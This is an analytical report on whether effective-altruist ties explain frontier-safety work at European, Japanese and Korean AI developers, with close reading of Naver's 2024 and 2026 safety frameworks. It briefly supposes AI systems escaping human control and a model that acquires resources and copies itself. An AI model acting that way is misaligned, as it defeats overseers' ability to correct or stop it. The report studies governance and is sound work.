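# Frontier-safety practice at European, Japanese and Korean AI developers, and what it says about effective altruism's role

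## The effective-altruist explanation and how these developers test it

Frontier safety is work on severe risks from highly capable AI models. These risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the most visible work of this kind, and Chinese developers publish less. One common explanation for the difference is effective altruism, a movement whose people, money and ideas reached the Western labs early and barely reached the Chinese ones. European, Japanese and Korean developers provide a test of that explanation because they have few visible ties to the movement.

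### How effective altruism came to AI

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. The movement took shape in Britain and the United States around 2010. Many early members gave to global health charities, and some chose high-paid careers so they could give more. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study EA as a philanthropic practice through its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how EA's members justify what they do.

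Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls attending the 2015 EA Global conference as a journalist and hearing mostly about AI risk. He complained in Vox that a movement about poverty was turning into one about computer science research, and *Effective altruism is a big tent* was a reply from inside the movement. Matthews now works for one of EA's main funders and thinks he was wrong. The people he met that year included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety research group Redwood Research.

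*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, treats EA ideas as foundational to the field and traces how they spread through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, helped by funding many such projects in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds university groups and shared workspaces to the list. The two workspaces it names, Constellation and LISA, are in Berkeley and London. A young engineer in Paris, Tokyo or Seoul has fewer chances to encounter any of this, which makes the developers there a useful test of the EA explanation.

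For this test, an EA tie is a documented link between a developer and the movement through its founders, staff, funders, advisers or contracted evaluators. Self-description is a poor guide. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now call themselves only people who work on AI safety. A company could employ several of them without mentioning effective altruism anywhere, so past employers and grants are better evidence.

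### Three versions of the explanation

The EA explanation is that labs do frontier-safety work largely because of effective-altruist staff, funding or ideas. People mean at least three different things by this, and the evidence for each is very different.

The strongest version of the explanation holds that EA ties are necessary, so a developer without them does no significant frontier-safety work. Few people say this outright, though some come close. A forum post, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), takes it as given that AI safety "emerged from the rat/EA communities" ("rat" is short for rationalist, a neighbouring online community). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode recorded after a two-week trip in July 2026, the host credits a handful of philanthropists with supporting fringe researchers until the Western field existed, and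 doubts that it would exist if the work had needed government approval. His claim is about independent philanthropy in general, of which EA money is a large part but not the whole.

A few years ago, China seemed to support the bold version, because both EA and AI safety work were scarce there. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), the forum writer Lao Mein guessed that ten to twenty people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. But Lao Mein drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that EA was a "toxic brand" in China because the idea of altruism itself put people off, and that the field would grow faster if it dropped the connection and paid good researchers well. A commenter blamed the language barrier instead and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody made the case competently.

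These are one person's estimate and two people's hunches, and the estimate is now out of date. Chinese output on frontier safety has grown more than tenfold since 2023, according to a count cited by The Cognitive Revolution, and most of it comes from universities. The host asked one professor with a long list of safety papers whether colleagues traded estimates of the probability of doom at lunch. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists the heads of two state-backed laboratories, in Beijing and Shanghai, among the country's most vocal scientists on the subject. So researchers can do this work without belonging to EA's social world, even if they read its papers. Whether companies do it without EA ties is a separate question, which Mistral or Naver can help to answer.

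A milder version is that the work would have happened without EA, but later or on a smaller scale. Commenters on Matthews's essay disagree about this. One sceptic thinks things would have gone much the same without EA, because films had long since spread the idea of dangerous machines. The sceptic adds that companies had their own reasons to pay for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because customers dislike a black box. A defender answers that EA-minded people took badly paid jobs to staff government safety institutes and outside evaluators, and that work done sooner is worth more even if somebody would have done it eventually.

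Another commenter did a rough search of citations to interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else. The gap is a problem for the sceptic's explanation, since every developer has customers. It is also weak evidence for the EA explanation, because the same three companies have been among the most capable developers, and a capability explanation would predict the same ranking. One participant suggests that early safety advocates may have helped to start the AI race by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI, though he admits that he has not checked the history. If he is right, EA influenced safety work partly by helping to bring about the labs that do it.

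The third version is that EA-linked people worked out what frontier-safety practice should consist of, and others copied their ideas. It is the best-documented version. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA funder Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how he and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, devised and pitched "responsible scaling policies" in 2023. Under such a policy, a company declares that training a model with a certain capability is unsafe unless certain protections are in place. Karnofsky hoped that many developers would adopt the practice and that regulators would later make it a minimum requirement. METR's Chris Painter gives the same origin in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) and adds that many people have built on the idea since.

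The practice of publishing a frontier-safety policy has spread to Korea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy, including the Korean internet company Naver. METR's index *Published company policies* also offers a draft framework that "pre-frontier" developers can use as a starting point. Other companies had promised a framework but not published it by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* then listed Mistral and China's Zhipu and MiniMax among those that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from the Seoul summit of May 2024, but had yet to publish their frameworks.

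The borrowed-ideas version of the explanation is hard to refute because almost any framework written after 2023 will resemble the earlier ones. A company that built its thresholds from another tradition, such as industrial product safety or ordinary cybersecurity, would be evidence against it. Even where the borrowing is obvious, a framework's resemblance to earlier ones does not show that anyone ran a test.

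### Frontier safety and content safety

The term "AI safety" covers more than severe risk, which causes much of the confusion about who does it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, a company with a good profanity filter does AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk.

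Content safety is work to stop a model producing offensive, illegal, biased or politically sensitive output. Examples include a Chinese chatbot cutting off a conversation about Tiananmen and a Korean or French one refusing to write a racial slur. Frontier safety, by contrast, deals with cases like the one in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles it had not met before. A developer would first test for that ability and, if it found it, would need much stronger information security.

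Content control doesn't show whether a developer takes frontier safety seriously. A developer may employ a large moderation team and never check whether its model could help someone misuse a pathogen. But heavy content control doesn't prove indifference to such risks. Executives at one large Chinese technology company insisted to the host of The Cognitive Revolution that they care about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and he found the industry far more preoccupied with autonomous agents than with censorship. Bias audits, privacy rules and hallucination benchmarks are useful, but a company can have all of them and still do nothing on frontier safety.

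### Six markers of practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed public scorecard, grading nine companies on 37 indicators. It covers current harms and corporate structure as well as severe risk, but it grades only Mistral among the five main developers considered here. A shorter list limited to frontier safety works better for companies that publish little. Practice is "thick" when an outsider could check it and it bears on a particular model or decision, and "thin" when it stays at the level of principle or concerns only content.

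| Marker | Thick practice | Thin practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | Names severe risks, the capability level that triggers action, and the action | Responsible-AI principles with no trigger |
| Reported dangerous-capability evaluations | Methods and results for a named model on weapons, cyberattack or autonomy | Toxicity scores, or a bare statement that tests took place |
| Published frontier-safety research | A continuing line of papers on deception, control, misuse or similar problems | An isolated paper, or work only on bias and accuracy |
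| Dedicated staff | A named team for severe risks with a say over releases | An ethics board or moderation team with a general remit |
| Outside testing before release | An independent body tests the model before launch and somebody publishes the findings | Outsiders attack the model only after launch |
| Stated condition for withholding a model | A written finding that would stop training or release | A promise to act responsibly |

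The first and last markers come from the same idea, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped the last marker, a pledge to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky defends Anthropic's change by arguing that rigid promises about an unpredictable future can force a company into bad decisions. A European developer that declines in 2026 to promise a unilateral pause is therefore less of an outlier than it would have been in 2024.

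All six markers record what companies make public. A firm that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will appear to do little safety work, and firms in some countries may have more reason than others not to publish.

### The developers and what each explanation predicts

This section relies mainly on evidence from five companies. Mistral, in Paris, trains general-purpose language models, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify the trained parameters. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, became known for language models for European governments and companies that want to keep control of their data. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, combines and evolves existing models and builds agents that automate parts of scientific research. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and trains the HyperCLOVA X models. LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's laboratory, trains the EXAONE models for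 industrial and scientific use. Smaller developers in Europe, Japan and Korea provide supporting cases.

If EA ties are what matters, European, Japanese and Korean developers should resemble Chinese ones in their safety practice, whereas they should do better if something about China holds that practice back. The host of The Cognitive Revolution suggests two such obstacles: China lacks a free-wheeling nonprofit sector, and companies there habitually leave safety standards to the government, so one might think it presumptuous to publish its own. He also heard, second-hand, that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been innovation for growth, and the China Media Project doubts that the Chinese government's safety rhetoric matches its practice. The lack of a free-wheeling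 nonprofit sector and the deference to government are better candidates than the pursuit of growth, since the French, South Korean and Japanese governments also want growth.

Another possible explanation is capability. A developer a year behind the leaders can reason that models as strong as its own have been public for a year, with every chance for misuse, and that no disaster followed. The host compares this with Meta's attitude when it released its earlier Llama models, and suspects that some Chinese start-ups think the same way. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum essay otherwise quite hostile to the Chinese government, likewise attributes part of the safety gap to the West's general lead in AI research rather than to any deep cultural difference. The remaining possible explanation is that companies do what a statute or regulator requires, roughly when the requirement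 takes effect.

| Explanation | What European, Japanese and Korean developers should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| EA ties are necessary | As thin as Chinese developers, with any exception traceable to a tie | Thick practice at a developer with no tie |
| EA makes the work larger or earlier | Some practice, but later and smaller than at equally capable developers with ties | Equal practice, equally early, without ties |
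| EA supplied ideas that others copied | Frameworks of the familiar shape after 2023, with or without ties | Frameworks with a clearly separate origin |
| Something specific to China suppresses the work | Thicker than Chinese developers of similar capability | Equally thin, or thinner |
| Capability drives the work | Thin while far behind, thicker as models approach the frontier | Thick practice far behind, or thin practice at the frontier |
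| Law drives the work | Thicker where a duty applies, from about the time it begins | Thick practice long before any duty, or none after it |

The explanations in several rows predict the same thing for most of these companies. All five trail the American leaders and have few visible EA ties, so evidence that they do little would fit both the necessary-ties version and the capability explanation. A trailing company with no ties that still publishes thresholds or test results would be more informative. Timing also helps, because a framework that appears just before a legal deadline suggests a different cause from one that appears a few weeks after a summit pledge.

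The comparison also depends on which Chinese and American companies are included. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of the reported difference between the two countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were removed from the American side. Chinese companies also differ from one another, with the big established technology firms apparently more careful than the start-ups. A company like Mistral could therefore resemble both DeepSeek and xAI, in which case its resemblance to DeepSeek would be poor evidence that either effective altruism or China had much to do with it.

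## How much effective-altruist presence these developers have

Effective altruism has a small following in Japan and South Korea and a tiny one in China, but in Germany it is nearly as common as in the United States, so not all the European and East Asian developers work far from the movement. For the test, though, a company's founders, investors and advisers matter more than who lives nearby, and much less is known about them.

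### Where effective altruists live

The best evidence on where effective altruists live is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs among people who identify with the movement. In *EA Survey 2020*, 39% of respondents lived in the United States, 14% in the United Kingdom and 7% in Germany. By 2024 the American share had fallen to 34.4%, while the British share was 13.5% and the German share was 7.0%, the third-largest of any country.

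Germany looks less marginal relative to its population. Americans make up 34.4% of respondents, which across roughly 340 million people comes to 0.10 percentage points per million. The figure is 0.20 for Britain, with 69 million people, and 0.083 for Germany, with 84 million. A German is therefore about four-fifths as likely as an American to be among the respondents.

Upper limits are enough to show roughly where the other countries stand. France had at least 30 respondents in 2020, but its share was below Canada's 4%. About 20% of the 2024 respondents lived outside the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Canada and Australia account for nearly 9 points of that, and low- and middle-income countries for about 7 more, around half of which comes from China, India, Brazil and the Philippines. That leaves 4 or 5 points for Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Israel, Singapore and others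 combined.

| Country | Share of respondents | Rate per head (United States = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| United States | 34.4% | 1 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 0.8 |
| France | Under 4% (2020) | 0.5 at most |
| Japan and South Korea together | Under 5% | 0.3 at most |
| China | Under 3.5% | 0.03 at most |

The true figures for the last three rows are probably well below these limits. Even so, the table shows differences among countries outside America that are easy to lump together. OscarD (2024), in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, made a similar comparison with 2022 data and was surprised to find northern and western Europe close to the English-speaking countries. A commenter then calculated 4.03 respondents per million people in the English-speaking members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2.96 per million in the other members. In 2024, 28% of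 European effective altruists outside Britain described themselves as highly engaged, compared with 24% of American effective altruists, and the Europeans gave AI risk a higher priority than the Americans did.

These survey figures depend on who chooses to respond. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* warns that many people don't, that response rates probably differ between groups, and that there is no full list of effective altruists to check the sample against. Estonia came top of OscarD's chart, and one of its organisers credited a few active people early on and, jokingly, getting members to fill out the survey. Most EA writing is in English, so the count may miss some sympathetic readers in Tokyo or Seoul. It may also miss people who have dropped the EA label, who are the ones a developer is most likely to hire.

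The country figures also go by where people live now. About a third of the respondents living in Britain in 2024 came from another country, and a French engineer who moved to London to work on AI safety counts towards Britain. That suits this report, because developers in Paris can no longer hire that engineer locally. A more serious limitation is that a head count doesn't measure individual influence, and a single founder or adviser could matter more to a company than several hundred students in the same city.

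Of Korea's Naver and France's Mistral, only Naver had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. This fits poorly with the idea that the number of effective altruists nearby determines how much safety work a company does. If it did, German developers would do more than French ones, and both would do more than Korean ones.

### Safety groups in Paris and Tokyo

Two of the main French safety organisations, SaferAI and CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), have a common origin in EffiSciences, a nonprofit that set out to make research more useful. Foresight Institute's profile *Simeon Campos* credits EffiSciences with training hundreds of French students in AI safety. Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences and later started SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risk and rates companies' safety frameworks. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, EffiSciences' former head of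 AI, now directs CeSIA. His personal site, *Charbel-Raphaël Segerie*, lists teaching jobs at AI-safety courses in London and Berkeley, so the French groups had some contact with the English-speaking field as they developed.

The only documented contact between these groups and Mistral is through CeSIA. *Announcing CeSIA* lists the company among the participants in a series of round tables, along with the OECD, Mozilla and French public bodies, including the data-protection and cybersecurity authorities. CeSIA's staff also presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of the organisations involved. So people at Mistral have probably heard professional advocates make the case for worrying about severe risk. But attending a round table is a much weaker connection than hiring an adviser or letting an outsider test a model, and it doesn't amount to an EA tie.

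CeSIA's early money is hard to classify. Its appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, reported that $150,000 had already come in, but the donors' motives can't be inferred from that total. Public money has since become important to its director's work. Segerie's *CV* (2026) lists European Commission funding for ML4Good, a series of safety bootcamps he founded, and a role from 2026 to 2028 as an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office. His consortium covers the risk that models manipulate people. An evaluator in this role could affect a European developer without being invited in.

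The Japanese groups have clearer links to effective altruism and much less money. In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI-safety company, and the Tokyo firm Araya held a conference on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, paid for the event and for some participants' travel. Organisers from the Centre for Effective Altruism later helped set up an online discussion group, which soon had nearly 150 members.

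The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, grew out of that conference, although its leaders are established Japanese scientists. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works on robots that carry out biology experiments. He helped draft government guidelines on AI research in 2017 and wrote about future machine intelligence in 2018, years before the conference. In his slide presentation *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) complains that long-term risks have received relatively little attention in Japan and that few Japanese researchers work on alignment. His outside adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. ALIGN then had about 100 active members in its online workspace. A year later Hayashi (2025), one of its directors, reported more than 290 community members. An EA grant helped bring these researchers together, but some of them were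 already interested in the subject.

AI Safety Tokyo is closer to effective altruism. Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, started it in January 2023 and paid the costs himself. In his Manifund appeal, he reports holding 47 weekly study groups in the first year, with an average of seven people at each. He claims, among other results, that at least four mid-career professionals and academics became "HEAs", or highly engaged effective altruists. Backers on the site pledged small sums. Open Philanthropy named the group as an example of work it would like to fund, but never funded it.

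Japanese safety organisations outside government still have little money. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, estimates in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that they employ the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. Koskinen is asking for $2.1 million, so he has a reason to stress the shortage, but he has published the spreadsheet behind his estimates. The government's AI Safety Institute received about $56 million in its latest supplementary budget. A Japanese company that wanted advice on severe risks could find willing volunteers, but few of them could do the work full-time.

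Neither city is a reliable guide to Heidelberg or Seoul. Germany has people who work on severe AI risk, including Daniel Privitera, one of the nine experts who led the drafting of the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Their presence is evidence of local expertise, but not that Aleph Alpha ever used it. The survey's low upper limit suggests that fewer effective altruists live near Naver and LG, but either company could still employ an influential one.

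### What the developers' own people and money show

Of the five developers, Sakana AI has the best-documented leadership, and nothing in its leaders' backgrounds points to effective altruism. Sakana AI's *Company Info* lists three founders: David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones. Ha led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, and Jones was also a researcher at Google. According to the University of Tokyo's speaker profiles, *登壇者プロフィール* (2024), Ito joined Japan's foreign ministry in 2001, where he worked on the US–Japan security relationship and a trade agreement with the EU, and interpreted for the prime minister. He later worked at the World Bank, the online marketplace Mercari and Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

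Sakana AI's investors look equally conventional. Chiang's *Sakana AI secures US$30M from Sony and co* lists the telecoms companies NTT and KDDI alongside Sony. Sakana AI's announcement of a later funding round, *Series B*, adds the venture arm of the software company Datadog, as well as MPower Partners, a Japanese fund that selects investments partly on environmental and social criteria. An interest in social benefit is not in itself a tie to effective altruism.

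Ito takes part in international discussions of AI governance, but he came to them through diplomacy and business. In 2026 he joined a commission of about 40 leaders under the United Nations' AI for Good programme. Sakana AI lists the heads of Nvidia and Pfizer among the other members. If Sakana's executives talk about responsible AI, his career is a more obvious explanation than effective altruism.

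Sakana has little contact with Tokyo's safety groups. Jones and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya and a co-founder of ALIGN, are both on the programme of *EU-Japan AI Bridge*, an event for researchers and start-ups. Jones's talk was about building a research laboratory in Japan. AI Safety Tokyo's *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") lists members and guests from Google, Amazon and the Rakuten Institute of Technology, along with the founder of Effective Altruism Japan, but nobody from Sakana.

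The search therefore found no effective-altruist presence at Sakana, but it could have missed some. Public records cover founders and large investors fairly well. They are much less likely to show a junior researcher's earlier fellowship, a small early investor or an evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement. A name missing from a group's member list also proves very little, since people can read the same papers without joining. The finding is still useful because an effective altruist with real power at Sakana would most likely be a founder, a board member or the head of a safety team, and people in those jobs tend to appear in public records.

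For Mistral, the CeSIA round tables are evidence only of contact. It is unknown whether its founders, investors or safety staff have EA ties, or whether anyone at Aleph Alpha, Naver or LG AI Research has any. "Unknown" is a weaker claim than "none found", which would imply that people's past employers and grants had been checked and no ties found. Funding ties are less likely at the two Korean companies, because a laboratory inside a conglomerate or a profitable search company has little need for outside philanthropists or sympathetic investors. EA influence there would have to come mostly through staff, advisers or published ideas.

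### The G42 framework

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is an example of a developer receiving outside advice. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about European rules, Campos (2025) mentioned that his organisation, SaferAI, had co-written G42's framework for managing severe risks. He said this briefly while describing SaferAI's achievements, so it is unclear how much of the text SaferAI contributed.

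Campos's background is in AI-safety training, a field close to effective altruism and partly built by it. Calling this an EA tie, in the sense used here, would require further evidence, such as a grant to SaferAI from an EA fund or a record of Campos's own involvement in the movement. SaferAI's funders have not been identified, so for now G42 is an example of influence from the AI-safety field and only a possible example of influence from EA.

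In either case, the influence comes through an outsider. A company promises a safety framework but has nobody on staff who has written one, so it brings in someone who already has a list of severe risks, a format for thresholds and a good knowledge of what other companies have published. Managers argue over the wording and approve it. Engineers then work with categories the outsider chose, even if nobody at the company has heard of effective altruism.

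Advisers' influence is also easy to overrate. They can write that a certain capability should trigger stronger security, but the company decides which tests to run, who reads the results and whether a bad result delays a launch. With outside help, a developer could meet the first of the six markers, a framework with thresholds, without meeting any of the other five.

The ideas themselves may have more than one source. Campos says SaferAI's published framework tries to combine the practices of frontier AI companies with ordinary risk management, and that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries have all arrived at similar steps. A framework written with his help would probably draw on both the responsible scaling policies of 2023 and safety engineering for reactors and aircraft, which long predates effective altruism. Tracing the adviser's funding would show who paid for the help, but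 finding out where the content came from would require comparing the texts.

Companies that hire no adviser can still adopt the same ideas by following rules. According to Campos, METR and the Western frontier developers took part in drafting the EU Code of Practice. A company in Paris or Heidelberg that follows the code is partly following METR's ideas, whatever its staff think of effective altruism.

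## Company documents from Korea: Naver, LG and others

Naver has published two safety frameworks, and the older one deals far more with severe risk. In June 2024 the company planned to check its most capable models regularly for signs that people could lose control of them. The July 2026 version covers the safety of search, shopping and other services and has no category for loss of control. LG AI Research has written a taxonomy of 226 risks, only a few of which concern AI systems escaping human oversight.

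### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. The company defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species" and adds that this goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. Misuse covers using AI to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise turning a system against its original purpose. Naver planned to manage loss of control through a schedule of reviews and misuse through a matrix.

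Naver bases its review schedule on how advanced a system is, sorting AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems. Hyperscale systems have no review cycle. Frontier systems, the most capable ones that exist now or will exist within a few years, should have a review every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Naver will decide how to review future systems once their abilities are clearer. The company accepts the amount of training computation as an indicator of performance because larger systems usually perform better.

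A sixfold rise in performance is hard to interpret. A model that gets 40% of exam questions right can't score six times higher, and a new model may improve greatly on one test and hardly at all on another. Training computation is easier to measure, but it misses gains from better data or from giving a finished model new tools. Naver also specifies when staff should check for risks, but not which tests they should run, what result would count as a warning, or how they should respond to one.

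The framework also doesn't place Naver's own model, HyperCLOVA X, in any of the three classes. In a blog post two months later, Naver (2024) called it a frontier model, which would put it on the three-month review schedule. About eight reviews would then have been due by July 2026, but the framework that Naver published that month doesn't mention any of them.

For misuse, staff ask whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and how much it needs safety guardrails.

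| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

A public chatbot would fall in the top row. Staff would ask whether it could do harm in a special use, such as making biochemical weapons, and would block the relevant abilities for ordinary users. A research tool for biochemists would fall in the bottom row, and Naver would open it only to qualified people.

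The "do not deploy" cell is the closest Naver comes to stating a condition for withholding a model, but Naver says only that such cases may exist "in theory" and gives no test result that would put a system there. The launch announcement is weaker still, because in it Naver promises only to delay deploying any system that needs extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until the company has reduced the risks.

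Naver's matrix sorts models by what they are for, whereas the frameworks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on what a model can do. Purpose is an awkward criterion because a developer's intentions don't limit what users ask of a general-purpose model. Naver addresses this by keeping dangerous abilities out of general use, which works only if someone has identified the model's dangerous abilities.

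The testing Naver describes is mostly about content. Its researchers built Korean datasets on social bias and sensitive questions, which the company applies to HyperCLOVA X. At a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024, participants looked for weaknesses in seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks could be relevant to severe risk, but the failures Naver reports from the event are biased and discriminatory answers. According to Naver's blog post, the company's regular red-teaming covers 14 areas, and the ones it names are hate speech, violence, bias, factual errors and copyright.

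The decision-making arrangements were more solid. Naver's Future AI Center, which opened in January 2024, brought teams together to discuss risks. A working group chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk committee made the final decision. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described the scheme as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

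### Where the 2024 wording came from

Naver's own account shows that it borrowed its risk categories from the first AI Safety Summit, which it attended in November 2023. In its August 2024 blog post, Naver says the summit identified three kinds of risk: technological limitations, misuse and loss of control. Naver mentions technological limitations only in passing in its framework and builds the framework's two tools around misuse and loss of control.

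The origin of the definition of loss of control is less certain. AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, surveys AI researchers on how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another question, it asks how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. AI Impacts published its latest results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), five months before Naver's framework. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

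Naver's definition leaves out extinction and permanence but keeps six words in the same order, "severe disempowerment of the human species". The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely, though a translator may have chosen it, since Naver also wrote for a Korean audience. Asia Business Daily described the risk more mildly, as people no longer being able to influence AI systems. Naver's blog post describes it as people giving AI too much power or leaving decisions to it altogether. These differences suggest that Naver adopted the term before settling on what it meant.

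Naver's review schedule appears to draw on Google DeepMind's. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024, exactly a month before Naver published its own. DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2023 policy paired a three-month interval with a fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's used a twofold increase. Naver could have taken the three-month interval from either Anthropic or DeepMind, but of the three developers only DeepMind used a sixfold increase.

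Naver had few other policies to draw on. METR counted three companies with detailed policies before the Seoul summit of May 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naver's odd choice of unit is also consistent with borrowing from DeepMind. A company inventing its own trigger would have little reason to choose a sixfold rise in performance, which is hard to measure, but a company simplifying DeepMind's rule for a general audience could easily do so.

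This evidence is circumstantial. Naver cites neither the survey nor any other company's framework. It comes closest to acknowledging an influence in the Korean text, where it mentions developing its framework in line with global trends. Naver likely borrowed the definition and the schedule, and very likely borrowed the number six.

If Naver did borrow these ideas, that supports the borrowed-ideas version of the EA explanation. They could have reached Naver through a government summit, a published survey and a rival's website. But DeepMind's interval was part of a larger procedure, which included tests designed to give warning before a model reached a specified dangerous ability and a plan for responding to models that triggered the warning. Naver's framework has the timetable but lacks the tests and the response plan.

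The misuse matrix looks more like Naver's own work. The three earlier policies have no close counterpart to it, or to the company's emphasis on "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds around its own language and culture. In the launch announcement, Naver said it planned to work with foreign governments and companies to identify risks particular to each culture. That goal has more to do with selling models abroad and avoiding offence there than with weapons or control.

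### Version 2.0

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026) calls its predecessor "Beta", a label that the original announcement didn't use. The new version starts from the people and businesses that a service might harm. It names three groups to protect: users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". For each group, Naver wants to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value and prevent unjust discrimination, which gives nine kinds of risk.

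An impact matrix then determines how much checking a service gets. The strictest checks apply to high-impact services in a "special domain", which Naver takes from the definition of high-impact AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act. These services need an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards. Teams must plan suitable measures in advance for low-impact services in the special domain and for ordinary services with a broad range of uses. Ordinary services with a narrow use and a low impact need some initial safety measures, and teams deal with further problems after launch.

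Even the strictest cell in Naver's matrix requires only an assessment. Naver says it uses evaluation results to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, so staff can presumably stop a launch, but nothing in the matrix corresponds to the old "do not deploy". Naver has also dropped the three-month schedule, the sixfold trigger, the use of computation as a yardstick and the example of biochemical weapons. A weapons case could still fit under the life and physical safety of members of society, but nothing in the document would prompt a product team to consider it.

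Staffing is where the new version is stronger. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief responsibility officer, and it describes the centre as a dedicated and independent organisation. Oversight now has three layers:

- Service teams carry out the framework when they develop models and run services.
- The AI Safety Center and a risk management working group guide and support those teams.
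- The board, through its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

The second and third layers largely continue the 2024 arrangement. The clearest addition is a permanent group that works only on AI safety, although this covers issues from discrimination to misleading AI-generated images.

Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports a presentation in which Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained why the company changed direction. Song said the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people. The framework gives the same reasons in more detail: Naver now puts AI into search and shopping, often combines its own models with other companies', and must follow a new AI law.

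On a sympathetic reading, version 2.0 fits what Naver now builds. A shopping assistant is much more likely to mislead a customer than to disempower humanity, and a company that uses somebody else's model is badly placed to test it for dangerous abilities. The 2024 schedule had no tests attached, so dropping it may have made little practical difference. According to Lee, Naver applied its updated review procedure to AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June 2026, from design through launch, but Lee's article gives no findings from that review.

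The change can also be read as a retreat. Naver still trains its own models, and it is moving towards agents that act for users with some independence, which makes questions of control more relevant than they were in 2024. A month before version 2.0 appeared, Naver's chairman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced a partnership on a gigawatt-scale "AI factory". The 2024 framework, in the copy now on Naver's website, mentions plans to work with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading AI developers. Version 2.0 omits the forum and names the UN Global Compact and two Korean bodies.

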